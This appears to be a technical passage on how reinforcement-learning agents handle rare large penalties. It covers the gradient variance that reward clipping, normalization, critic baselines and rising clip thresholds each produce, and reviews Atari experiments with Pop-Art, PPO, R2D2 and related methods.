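Adam fully compensates for dividing all rewards by the same constant. Dividing by 2000 before training shrinks the gradient from -15.4 to -0.008 in a minibatch with a penalty. Its size is then well below the limit of 0.5, so gradient-norm clipping no longer affects it. The ordinary gradients also become 2000 times smaller, but Adam cancels the common factor. With gradient-norm clipping on and reward clipping and normalization off, the average step is then -0.09 learning rates instead of +0.84.

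## What happens to gradient variance when the penalty is kept at full size

Suppose an engineer turns off every stage that shrinks the penalty. The average update in the shortcut example is then -0.25, as it should be, but the agent learns from individual batches, whose updates vary greatly. Keeping the penalty at full size causes this noise, which grows with $M$ even if the expected penalty stays the same.

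### How the noise grows with the penalty

Let $s$ be the score of a sampled shortcut, which is 0.5 for the agent that takes the shortcut half the time. The penalty contributes $X = -sM$ to the gradient with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, so

$$\mathbb{E}[X] = -s\,pM, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[X] = s^2M^2\,p(1-p) = s^2\,(pM)\,(1-p)\,M.$$

If the penalty becomes rarer and larger while $pM$ stays fixed, the mean does not change, but the variance grows almost in proportion to $M$. Averaging over $N$ sampled shortcuts divides the variance by $N$, so the standard error relative to the mean is

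$$\frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[X]/N}}{|\mathbb{E}[X]|} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

The score and the size of the penalty cancel out of the relative error. Reducing that error to 10% takes about $100/p$ shortcuts, enough to observe about 100 penalties. The expected penalty in the table stays at 2, as in the shortcut example.

| Probability of the penalty | Size of the penalty | Variance per shortcut | Shortcuts needed for 10% error |
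|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 9 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 99 | 9900 |
| 0.001 | 2000 | 999 | about 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 9999 | about 1,000,000 |

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) derive an equivalent formula in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, which studies gradients computed by differentiating a physics simulator. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) gives a related limit. If all the reward comes from an event of probability $p$, the policy gradient's signal-to-noise ratio is at most $\sqrt p$, or about 0.03 for the shortcut example.

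An agent does not need 10% accuracy if the update points in the right direction. But ordinary rewards favor the shortcut and offset part of the penalty, so the net gradient is smaller than the penalty's contribution alone. Across samples of both actions, the per-sample gradient has a mean of -0.25 and a variance of 500, so it takes about 8000 samples for the standard error to fall to the size of the mean. The gradient from a batch points away from the shortcut only if the batch contains more than about half the expected number of penalties, which gives the following percentages.

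| Samples per batch | Average number of penalties | Batches that point away from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 2048 | 1.0 | 64% |
| 16,384 | 8.2 | 91% |
| 40,000 | 20 | 99% |

With minibatches of 64, the agent can still learn to avoid the shortcut, because updates in the wrong direction are typically only +0.25, while an update with a penalty is about -15.4. The learning rate has to be small enough for these updates to average out before the policy changes much. For example, to keep one penalty from moving the log-odds by more than 0.1, plain gradient ascent needs a learning rate of about 0.0065. Each minibatch then lowers the log-odds by 0.0016 on average, so the agent needs about 40,000 samples to lower them by 1. If the penalty were ten times rarer and ten times larger, the learning rate would have to be ten times smaller and learning would take ten times as long.

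The noise is also easy to underestimate. With raw rewards, an event-free minibatch in the shortcut example has a measured gradient variance of about 0.06 per sample, while the true value is 500. An engineer who measures the variance in a few minibatches will probably conclude that the gradient is precise. Onoda and colleagues study a method that mixes two gradient estimators and gives more weight to the one with the lower measured variance. Near a sudden change in the simulated physics, this method can favour an estimator whose measured variance is low only because its samples missed the rare large gradients. On standard robot tasks, however, Onoda and colleagues got strong results from this kind of weighting without testing for missed events, so the problem does not arise everywhere.

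Researchers on self-driving cars have a similar concern about crashes. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, compare the usual gradient estimate with one that sets the gradients of all normal samples to zero. They prove that the variance of the usual estimate is at least $1/p$ times that of the other if the normal gradients average to zero and squared gradients are as large on average in normal samples as in critical ones.

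Neither condition holds in the shortcut example. The ordinary samples contribute +0.25 to the gradient, and nearly all the variance comes from the penalties. Removing the ordinary samples would lower the variance by only about 0.1% and change the average gradient from -0.25 to -0.50. The theorem describes a rare signal among many noisy samples of similar size, so selecting critical data suits that problem better than it suits a rare large penalty. In an earlier preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng also warn that selecting only crashes may be wrong. The agent also needs data on near misses.

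### Why a state baseline does not help

Policy-gradient methods reduce variance by subtracting a baseline from each return, usually the critic's value $V(s)$. Because $V(s)$ depends only on the state, it shifts the returns of a successful shortcut and a failed one by the same amount, and they remain 2001 apart.

The variance of the reward in a state has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r \mid s) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_a\big[Q(s,a)\big]}_{\text{choice of action}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_a\big[\operatorname{Var}(r \mid s,a)\big]}_{\text{luck after the action}}.$$

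For the agent that takes the shortcut half the time, the choice of action contributes 0.25 to the reward's variance and luck contributes 2000. A state baseline can't remove either part. It can remove only the noise added by a nonzero average reward, so even the best state baseline reduces the gradient's variance per sample only from 500.06 to 500.00.

An accurate action-value critic would remove the noise from chance failures. If the update uses $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ instead of the observed reward minus $V(s)$, the shortcut has an advantage of -0.5005 whether or not it fails, and the safe action has +0.5005. Multiplying these by their scores of +0.5 and -0.5 gives -0.25 in both cases. Every sample gives the exact gradient, so the variance is zero.

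The difficulty is now in the critic's regression, which must still learn that the shortcut is worth -1.001. The average return over $n$ observed shortcuts has a standard error of about $63/\sqrt n$, which equals the margin of 1.001 at about 4000 shortcuts. An agent that takes the shortcut half the time needs about 8000 samples to observe that many, the same number at which the direct policy gradient's error equalled its mean.

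The critic can still make better use of the data, because it can learn from stored samples and from similar states over the whole run, whereas a standard policy-gradient method discards its samples after a few updates. Some agents also use a separate cost critic for failures.

*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which gradients based on sampled returns and scores had high variance. PPO's ratio clipping prevented catastrophic instability but did not reduce the variance much. Gradients computed by differentiating an accurate critic were stable. These gradients depend on the critic's slope with respect to the action, so an error in the critic directly affects the direction of the update.

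Large penalties can also make the critic harder to train. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) used PPO with a speed penalty to stabilize two simulated robots, a two-link pendulum and a robot arm. When the penalty was uncapped, rare high-speed samples strongly influenced the critic's squared error, which was much larger than with the cap. The arm's controller succeeded only when the penalty was capped.

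This is a practical argument for clipping, though the diagnostic comparison used only one random seed. Capping also shrinks the critic's targets, which lowers its squared error even if its relative error does not improve. The speed penalty was only meant to help the agent reach a stable position, so reducing it did not hide the outcome the task was about.

### Rare events in the critic's training data

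Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) examined the critic's problem directly in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. In their model, the next state comes from a mixture of normal dynamics $f$ and rare-event dynamics $g$:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = (1-p)\,f(s' \mid s,a) + p\,g(s' \mid s).$$

The probability $p$ may vary between states but does not depend on the agent's action, as with a failed network link or a sudden gust of wind. By definition, the agent cannot reach the rare-event states through the normal dynamics, and together these states must have a large effect on the value function.

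The shortcut example fits this model if a gust of wind occurs with probability 0.001 whatever the agent does. The reward may depend on the action, so the gust can bring a penalty of 2000 on the shortcut and no penalty on the safe path. The model does not cover a crash whose probability depends on how the agent steers.

Their bias and variance analysis splits the estimated value into contributions from normal states and from rare-event states. Of $n$ observed transitions, about $(1-p)n$ are normal and only $pn$ involve a rare event, so errors in the normal part are negligible by comparison. The remaining error comes from estimating the transitions and rewards of the rare-event states. The algorithm estimates both from the same few samples, so their errors can be correlated, and this correlation determines the bias and variance in the analysis.

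The split matters because an earlier analysis of value estimates gives bounds that depend on the least-observed transition, and these would be very loose if applied to the whole system at once. Frank and colleagues simplify the algebra by assuming that the system returns to its previous state after a rare event, as a network does after a repair.

Their remedy is to make rare events more frequent in a simulator and weight each sample to correct for the change. They compared this with TD(λ), a standard form of temporal-difference learning, which trains the critic partly on its own predictions for later states. Both methods evaluated a fixed policy, so the experiments measure how well a critic learns, not how well an agent chooses actions.

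The first experiment used randomly generated environments with ten ordinary states and one rare-event state. The rare event had a probability of 0.001 per step and a reward of about 10,000, while ordinary rewards averaged about 1. TD(λ) received 2300 real transitions for every one that the new method received, so each set of 2300 had a 90% chance of including at least one rare event. TD(λ) still had larger errors than the new method when averaged over 70 runs.

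The second experiment used a simulated telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. The policy first built a tree of nine links, so any failed link cut off part of the network. Each link failed about once in four years, and undelivered traffic brought heavy penalties. Rewards ranged from about -10 million to 100,000, so the learning rate had to start at $2^{-15}$, or about 0.00003. Over 2000 episodes of ten simulated years each, TD(λ) converged slowly and its estimates varied widely. The new method converged quickly, settling on a failure rate of about once every 54 days per link. On longer runs TD(λ) reached the same value as the new method, as expected of a noisy method that keeps the penalty at full size.

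### When temporal differences need fewer rare events

A critic can learn without observing many rare events if the event is the end of a chain of fairly likely steps, as Cheng and Weare (2024) show in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*. They compare the Monte Carlo method, which directly averages complete outcomes, with least-squares temporal-difference learning. The least-squares method estimates the transitions between states from short pieces of experience, then solves a set of linear equations for the values.

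A simple example shows where the saving comes from. Suppose a disaster requires three slips in a row, each with probability 0.1, so that its total probability is 0.001. Direct averaging needs about 100,000 attempts for a relative error of 10%. Now suppose an engineer can start the agent at each of the three stages and observe one step at a time. With $n$ observations per stage, the squared relative errors of the three estimated probabilities add up to about

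$$3 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1\,n} = \frac{27}{n},$$

which reaches the required $0.1^2$ at $n = 2700$. The total is 8100 observed steps instead of about 111,000. For a disaster that requires six slips, the numbers are about 32,000 steps and 100 million attempts.

The saving disappears if every attempt starts at the first stage. A tenth of the attempts then reach the second stage, and a hundredth reach the third. Multiplying the three observed frequencies gives the number of disasters divided by the number of attempts, which is the direct average.

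Cheng and Weare prove a general version for systems with $n$ states. The amount of data needed for a given relative accuracy grows no faster than $n^3$, even in systems where direct averaging needs an amount that grows exponentially. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The starting states must cover the whole system, with a probability of at least a constant divided by $n$ for each state.
- Steps with probabilities above a fixed minimum must connect the states.
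- Long jumps must become rapidly less likely with distance.

One experiment compared the least-squares method with direct averaging on chains of $n = 20$, 40 and 80 states, in which the agent tends to stay near the middle or one of the ends. The time to escape from the middle grows exponentially with the length of the chain, even though each move to a neighbouring state has a probability of at least 0.13. Both methods were used to estimate the average escape time and the probability of reaching the far end before the near one. For both quantities, the relative squared error of the least-squares method grew more slowly than $n^3$, while that of direct averaging grew exponentially.

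The choice of starting states was crucial. In another test, Cheng and Weare drew the starting states from the chain's long-run distribution, which gives little probability to the states between the wells. The error of the least-squares method then also grew exponentially, and with 80 states the method usually failed to produce an estimate. A reinforcement learning agent that collects its own data is likely to have this problem, because it spends little time in the states that lead to a failure.

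The shortcut example has no such saving because its penalty arrives in a single step of probability 0.001, with no intermediate states to learn from. The theorem also covers only a table of values for a fixed policy, not a neural network, and the method solves for all the values at once. Cheng and Weare note that ordinary online temporal-difference learning, which makes one small correction at a time, converges very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur.

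### The best clip level for one batch

When the agent has few penalties to learn from, clipping can reduce the error of a gradient estimate. Suppose the code keeps a fraction $c$ of the penalty, so that it counts as $cM$. The estimate's expected size falls from $pM$ to $cpM$, which introduces a bias, but its variance falls by a factor of $c^2$. Leaving out the constant factor $s^2$, the mean squared error for a batch of $N$ shortcuts is

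$$\text{MSE}(c) = (pM)^2\left[(1-c)^2 + c^2\,\frac{1-p}{pN}\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c^* = \frac{pN}{pN + 1 - p} \approx \frac{pN}{1 + pN}.$$

For a batch of 64 shortcuts, $pN = 0.064$, and the expected squared error is smallest when the penalty is scaled to about 6% of its full size. The penalty of 2000 should therefore count as about 120. This is the strongest statistical case for clipping. At full size, the error is almost four times the quantity being estimated. Even ignoring the penalty completely gives a smaller error than keeping it at full size whenever the batch contains fewer than one penalty on average.

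But an agent trains on many batches. Averaging over $B$ independent batches divides the variance by $B$ and leaves the bias unchanged. The table shows the typical error, as a percentage of the penalty's true contribution, for batches of 64 shortcuts.

| Fraction of the penalty kept | 1 batch | 18 batches | 100 batches | 1000 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6% | 97% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
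| 50% | 204% | 68% | 54% | 50% |
| All | 395% | 93% | 40% | 13% |

Keeping the whole penalty becomes more accurate than keeping the fraction $c^*$ once

$$B > 2 + \frac{1}{pN},$$

which here means from the 18th batch on. By then the agent has taken the shortcut about 1150 times and has probably met the penalty once. A run of a million steps is far longer than that.

The 6% rule also favours the wrong action on average, because it clips the penalty to 120 and the shortcut stays attractive until the penalty reaches 999. The fraction that minimizes squared error for a single batch reaches 50%, the break-even point in this example, only when a batch contains about one penalty on average. In smaller batches, the clip level that minimizes squared error is too low to favour the right action.

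Shrinking every penalty by the same factor does not make the number of penalties less random. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) makes this point about language-model training with few successful answers. Clipping can make the update smaller, but it cannot add successes or remove the sampling noise that comes from having so few.

The comparison over many batches assumes that the policy stays nearly the same while the noise averages out. With a high learning rate, one full-size penalty can change the policy so much that the next batches come from a different distribution. In that case, clipping makes training more stable. A lower learning rate also prevents such jumps without introducing a bias, but it slows down all learning.

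### Clipping thresholds that rise over time

With $B$ batches of data, the best threshold $c^*$ is about $pNB/(1+pNB)$ of the full penalty, and this fraction approaches 1 as data accumulates. A possible compromise is therefore to start with a low threshold and raise it during training, which would limit the noise early on without leaving a permanent bias.

In *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023) prove that this works for a critic. Their proof allows heavy-tailed rewards with infinite variance and assumes only that the average of $|r|^{1+\kappa}$ is finite for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, where $\kappa = 1$ corresponds to finite variance. If the critic's update vector $g_t$ at step $t$ is longer than a threshold $b_t$, their algorithm skips the update instead of shortening the vector.

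Let $u$ be an upper bound on the average of $\lVert g_t\rVert^{1+\kappa}$. Skipping the long updates then has two effects:

$$\text{bias} \le u\,b_t^{-\kappa}, \qquad \text{average squared length of the remaining updates} \le u\,b_t^{1-\kappa}.$$

Raising the threshold reduces the bias but, for $\kappa$ below 1, lets in more noise. Cayci and Eryilmaz balance the two with

$$b_t = (ut)^{1/(1+\kappa)}$$

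and a suitably small learning rate. The critic's mean squared error then falls at least as fast as $T^{-\kappa/(1+\kappa)}$ over $T$ steps, or $1/\sqrt T$ when the variance is finite. If none of the critic's input features is redundant, the simpler threshold $b_t = t$ gives a faster rate of $T^{-\kappa}$ for $\kappa$ below 1. These results assume that a linear function of the features can represent the true values. Otherwise an approximation error remains.

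The simulated rewards included random noise with infinite variance. Ordinary temporal-difference learning often had very large errors, and in one example with 64 states its average error increased during training. With the rising threshold, the critic converged in the same environments on the same sampled rewards. Two further tests with 256 states and heavier-tailed noise had similar results.

The paper also shows that an actor using this critic comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4-2/\kappa}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about 64 times as many samples when the variance is finite, and 256 times as many at $\kappa = 1/2$. The guarantee also requires the agent to keep trying every action that the best policy would use.

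More recent theory on general stochastic optimization supports the rising threshold. *Weak-$L^\alpha$ Noise, Strong Guarantees* (Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026) finds that gradient descent on smooth convex problems only reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum when the clipping level is fixed. A matching lower bound shows that the remaining error is unavoidable. If the level grows with the planned length of the run, the error shrinks towards zero as runs get longer. The required growth has the same exponent as in Cayci and Eryilmaz's rule. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026) adds that clipping need not improve averaged gradient descent, and that it can change where the method converges when the noise is asymmetric, as it is to an extreme degree in the shortcut example.

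Standard training code does not follow this theory. *Why is Normalization Preferred?* (2026) notes that most analyses of heavy-tailed noise use clipping thresholds that increase during training, unlike clipping in practice. PPO's usual gradient-norm limit of 0.5 stays constant throughout training.

The shortcut example has finite variance, so an agent could learn its value without clipping. It still shows how a rising threshold would treat a rare penalty. For an agent that always takes the shortcut, the average squared reward is about $pM^2$, or 4000. If we ignore the critic's own predictions, the rule with $\kappa = 1$ gives $b_t = \sqrt{pM^2t}$, which exceeds $M$ once

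$$t > \frac1p = 1000.$$

The algorithm therefore begins to accept penalties around when the first one is expected, and on average it skips only one. But this requires a value of $u$ that already accounts for the penalty. An engineer who estimated $u$ from data without penalties would get about 1. The threshold would then reach 2000 only after four million steps, and the algorithm would skip about 4000 penalties before learning from one.

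## Atari experiments with and without reward clipping

Researchers have trained the same agent with and without reward clipping mainly on Atari games. According to Sullivan and colleagues, the highest possible score is 10 in Surround and 89 million in Video Pinball. The experiments are therefore a good test of how an agent handles rewards of very different sizes, but a weaker test of rare penalties, because few of the games contain them.

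### Replacing clipping with Pop-Art

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* contains the most direct comparison. It begins with the regression test described earlier, in which every thousandth target is 65,535. Each run lasted 5000 examples, so the large target appeared only about five times. The researchers tried a grid of learning rates for each method and repeated the runs 50 times. Plain gradient descent worked best at a rate of about 0.0003, and its error hardly fell between the large targets. Normalization worked best at about 0.003, with or without Pop-Art's correction of the last layer, and errors were clearly lowest with the correction.

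The Atari experiment used Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces its tendency to overestimate values. One version clipped both rewards and prediction errors, as is standard. Two others clipped neither, and one of these used Pop-Art. The researchers recorded the typical length of the gradient in each of 57 games. Across the middle 95% of games, this length varied by more than six orders of magnitude without clipping, by almost four with clipping and by less than two with Pop-Art, where it ranged from about 1 to 20. With a spread of six orders of magnitude, any single learning rate is far too high for some games or far too low for others.

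After 200 million frames of training, the Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where 0% is a random player and 100% is a human tester, Pop-Art's median advantage over the clipped agent was 0.4% and its mean advantage was 34%. The mean is hard to reconcile with the raw scores in the paper's appendix. In Video Pinball, the human beat the random player by only 1411 points, and Pop-Art scored about 254,000 points less than the clipped agent. That game alone should pull the mean far below zero, though it has no such effect on the median or the count of games.

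A median near zero might suggest that clipping hardly matters, but the scores on individual games changed a great deal.

| Game | Random player | Human | Double DQN with clipping | Double DQN with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 258 | 2413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Centipede | 2091 | 12,017 | 5409 | 49,066 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6952 | 2711 | 4964 |
| Time Pilot | 3568 | 5229 | 8339 | 4870 |
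| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Star Gunner, Chopper Command and Wizard of Wor, the Pop-Art agent scored slightly less than a random player. The clipped agent's scores in this table come from an earlier paper, so some of the differences on individual games may be due to chance or training details.

In Ms. Pac-Man, Pop-Art improved performance and visibly changed the agent's behaviour. A pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1600 (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018, *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets*). With clipped rewards both count as 1, and the agent ate pellets without chasing ghosts, whereas with Pop-Art it chased them.

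Learning from true rewards can also lower the score, as it did in Time Pilot. The Pop-Art agent learned to quickly shoot a mothership, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more points in the long run. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so they optimized only for rewards in the next dozen seconds or so. The Pop-Art agent was better at maximizing these short-term rewards, which led it to a worse strategy for the whole game.

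Clipping also did well with a stronger agent. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) trained R2D2, a successor of DQN with a memory, for a billion frames on each of the 57 games. Among agents with a single value output, clipping gave a clearly higher mean score than Pop-Art, square-root compression or the paper's own method, though with only one run per game. The paper attributes this to the design of many Atari games, which suits collecting many rewards regardless of their size. In Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, pursuing clipped rewards could even lead to a higher total score, so the gain from hunting ghosts in the earlier experiment doesn't carry over to every agent.

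R2D2 also learned well without clipping or rescaling. Schaul and colleagues attribute this mainly to Adam, which fits the earlier calculation that Adam cancels any constant factor in the gradients. When they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, R2D2 performed about as well as a random player at every learning rate they tried.

### PPO with clipping on and off

Sullivan and colleagues made a similar comparison for PPO. They added five techniques from DreamerV3, including symlog and the two-hot critic, to a well-tested PPO implementation. They trained agents on all 57 games, both with and without reward clipping, using three random seeds. They also ran each technique on its own and removed one at a time from the full set.

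With reward clipping, adding all five techniques to PPO made little difference, and adding symlog alone lowered the scores. Without clipping, ordinary PPO did much worse, and the five techniques together recovered most of the loss. Most of this recovery came from symlog, which greatly improved the scores on its own and was the only technique whose removal from the set hurt performance on Atari. PPO with all five techniques and unclipped rewards still finished slightly behind ordinary PPO with clipping, which is much simpler. Automatically tuning the learning rate and two other settings did not improve the modified agent.

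The strong effect of symlog suggests that large critic errors hinder the policy's learning when rewards aren't clipped. Symlog changes only how the critic learns, and the advantages still contain the rewards at full size. The experiments gave the critic's error a weight of 0.5 and limited the gradient norm to 0.5, as in the earlier example where a large critic error uses up nearly all of the combined gradient and the policy learns almost nothing. Unclipped Atari returns can run into the thousands, so this could happen in most updates. Symlog shrinks the critic's errors, which leaves more of the gradient for the policy.

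This experiment also does not show how PPO would treat a rare penalty at full size, because it removed only reward clipping and kept advantage normalization, ratio clipping, gradient-norm clipping and Adam. Each batch of 16,384 steps was split into four minibatches of 4096. If the code normalizes advantages separately in each minibatch, as the official PPO code does, the expected update in the shortcut example is still +0.06 at that minibatch size, so an agent with these settings would learn to take the shortcut even without reward clipping.

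### Large rewards that crowd out small ones

Unclipped rewards can harm learning even without noise. Dann and Thangarajah studied reward progressivity, their term for the tendency of rewards in some tasks to grow as the task goes on. A value network's errors usually grow with its targets, so states with large returns dominate its training, and it becomes less accurate in the early states with small rewards. If the agent has to play those early states well to reach the large rewards, its progress stalls.

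In their game Ponglantis, rewards rise about a thousandfold at the switch from Pong to Atlantis. They reduced the Atlantis rewards to find out how large a jump each method could handle. Square-root compression worked much better once the jump was down to about a hundredfold, while Pop-Art learned reliably only when it was down to about tenfold. When they put Atlantis first, all the agents improved steadily. The main problem for Pop-Art was therefore the order of the rewards, not simply their range.

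Their second test, Exponential Pong, doubles the reward for each point the player has already scored, up to a factor of about a million. Pop-Art and square-root compression essentially failed. Pop-Art's prediction errors were stable briefly but began to spike once the agent reached middling scores. Spectral DQN, which splits each reward into components of limited size, eventually beat the computer player comfortably. The results were less one-sided on six ordinary Atari games. Spectral DQN was clearly ahead in Bowling, Chopper Command and Video Pinball, but behind square-root compression in Centipede.

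A rare large penalty could interfere with learning from small rewards in the same way. In the shortcut example, the running standard deviation settles at about 45, so a difference of 1 between ordinary rewards shrinks to about 0.02 after scaling. But large rewards in Ponglantis are frequent once the agent reaches Atlantis, so the network has plenty of data on them. The experiments show how large rewards affect learning from small ones, but not whether an agent can learn about a large outcome that occurs once in a thousand attempts.

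Crowding out can also occur between games when a single network learns all of them. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained the IMPALA agent on all 57 Atari games at once. They kept a separate running mean and standard deviation for each game. The policy had to identify the game from the screen. The table shows the median score across games, where 100% is again human level.

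| Agent | With reward clipping | Without reward clipping |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without clipping or Pop-Art, the agent learned nothing on at least half of the games. A control with a separate value output for each game, but no normalization, did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so Pop-Art's improvement came from the rescaling, not the extra outputs. Pop-Art helps mostly by giving each game a similar influence on the shared network. Within one game, it leaves the ratio between a penalty and a positive reward unchanged.

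This version of Pop-Art also divides the policy's advantages by the running standard deviation. In the shortcut example, this kind of scaling gave the right sign once the statistics had settled. However, Hessel and colleagues apply the learning step before updating the statistics, so the first penalty in that example would be divided by the old standard deviation of 0.5 and count as about -4000. The original order, which updates the statistics first, limits the size of the scaled penalty. Hessel and colleagues found that the original order was not necessary on their tasks, but their agent also clipped the gradient norm, which would limit the damage from such a spike.

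Pohlen and colleagues tried Pop-Art in an agent that learns partly from human demonstrations, and it did significantly worse than their square-root compression. They suggest that batches contained highly rewarding states from the start, before Pop-Art's running statistics had adapted, and that these early updates may have badly disrupted the network.

In the same study, Hessel and colleagues also trained on 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments, using a reward formula that treats gains and losses differently. It applies the tanh function to each reward, then multiplies gains by 5 and limits losses to at most 0.3 in size. A gain of 1 becomes about 3.8, while a penalty of 2000 becomes a penalty of 0.3. The penalty then counts for less than a tenth as much as the gain, whereas the two would count equally if rewards were clipped to between -1 and 1. The formula was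 meant to help exploration and makes sense if losses in those tasks are harmless, but it would be a poor default for a task with a catastrophic outcome.

### What recent Atari agents do

Many Atari experiments still clip rewards. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains on rewards of -1, 0 and 1 and reports the raw game scores. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) stores only the signs of rewards for training, which has the same effect as clipping, although it leaves rewards unclipped while the agent plays. Even *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a paper on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, clips rewards, although the agent in its Atari experiment is risk-neutral. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) repeats the old objection that clipping prevents the agent from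 telling a reward of 1 from one of 1000.

Agents built for the highest scores more often leave rewards unclipped and compress the learned values. By 2021, according to Dann and Thangarajah, square-root compression had become the dominant method for unclipped rewards on Atari, and Agent57, then the leading agent, used it. DreamerV3 uses the exponentially spaced critic bins described earlier. Sullivan and colleagues explain that, for its policy, it divides returns by a running average of the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only when that distance is greater than 1. In the shortcut example, the distance is exactly 1 because the penalty is too rare to affect either percentile, so DreamerV3 would leave the penalty of 2000 at full size. This rule preserves rare penalties unusually well compared with the other scaling rules in these agents. The policy still depends on the critic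 and the reward predictor having learned how often the penalty occurs.

Some tests of robustness to reward scale don't show whether an agent learns from rare large penalties. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compares a learned update rule, Disco103, with other methods on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. It multiplies all rewards by a constant and counts the new scale as usable if the agent keeps at least 80% of its original reward rate. An agent can pass this test and still ignore a rare penalty, because the scaling doesn't change the penalty's size relative to the gains.

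### Games with large negative rewards

Most large rewards in Atari games are positive, and a competent agent gets them often. If clipping removes the extra reward for eating a ghost, the agent scores fewer points than it could, but it doesn't incur a large penalty. The few games with important negative rewards are therefore more informative, even though none closely matches the shortcut example. The table gives the scores of the two Double DQN agents in three of these games.

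| Game | Random player | Human | Double DQN with clipping | Double DQN with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | -17,098 | -4337 | -9022 | -13,585 |
| Pitfall | -229 | 6464 | -30 | -3 |
| Tennis | -23.8 | -8.3 | -22.8 | +12.1 |

In Skiing, the player loses points for the time the run takes. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) explains that each missed gate adds five seconds, which the game applies only at the finish. Clipping reduces the total penalty for missed gates to -1, the same as the penalty for a single step, so the agent has almost no reason to steer through the gates. The paper concludes that clipping prevents Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, from learning the game.

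Yet the clipped agent in the table did better than the Pop-Art agent. The discount factor is a likely reason. Suppose the agent is about to finish with a time penalty $P$, and one more step costs a time $c$. Waiting for one step changes the discounted return from $-P$ to $-c-\gamma P$, which is an improvement if

$$(1-\gamma)P > c.$$

One step lasts four frames, or about 0.067 seconds. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and two missed gates, the left side is $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$ seconds, which is longer than a step, so an agent with true rewards gains by delaying the finish. For a clipped agent, $P$ and $c$ are both 1, so it gains by finishing as soon as possible, and it skis quickly but ignores the gates.

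Learning to take the gates in Skiing requires a longer horizon. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* puts the minimum discount factor at about 0.998, because the penalty comes hundreds of steps after the mistake. At 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away has less than 1% of its weight. Schaul and colleagues passed human level in about two billion frames with unclipped rewards and a discount factor of 0.997. Starting the critic's predictions near the average return helped, since the critic could otherwise need 500 million frames just to learn how negative the values were. The agent in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) learned which earlier states predicted the final penalty and trained on those predictions instead of the game's own rewards. It solved Skiing in under 1.5 billion steps.

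Skiing thus confirms that clipping can hide an important penalty, and that removing clipping may not be enough. But the difficulty in Skiing is that the penalty is delayed, not that it is rare, since a poor skier misses gates on every run.

Pitfall roughly reverses the shortcut example, since small negative rewards are common and large positive ones are rare. *Go-Explore* (2019) found that clipping gives so much weight to avoiding the small losses that learning becomes "nearly impossible", and it multiplied the rewards by 0.001 instead. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) observes that agents in Pitfall and Tennis learn to do nothing, for example by never serving in Tennis. Both Pitfall scores in the table are close to zero, which fits this description. Pop-Art trained on the unclipped rewards and still did not find the treasure,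 so exploration is a separate obstacle. The improvement in Tennis probably has little to do with the size of rewards, because the game awards single points, which clipping does not change.

The closest Atari case to a rare large penalty is the score rollover in Asterix. The game's six-digit score counter returns to zero at a million points, which gives the agent a reward of -1,000,000 in a single step. Schaul and colleagues note that the best policy is to stop scoring just before the reset. Clipping turns the penalty into -1, so an agent with clipped rewards has no reason to stop. Toromanoff and colleagues also mention a score counter that rolls over and causes a sudden negative score, among other quirks that can distort Atari results.

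In Schaul and colleagues' experiments, Pop-Art collapsed repeatedly in Asterix. They blame its short memory, which lets each reset change the scale abruptly. Their own method stayed stable. It divides errors by a scale that it computes from all the data the agent has ever seen:

$$\sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}(r) + \operatorname{Var}(\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[R^2].$$

Here $\gamma$ counts as a variable because it drops to zero at the end of an episode. If the current batch gives a larger value, the method uses that instead, so that the first huge reward cannot cause an enormous update.

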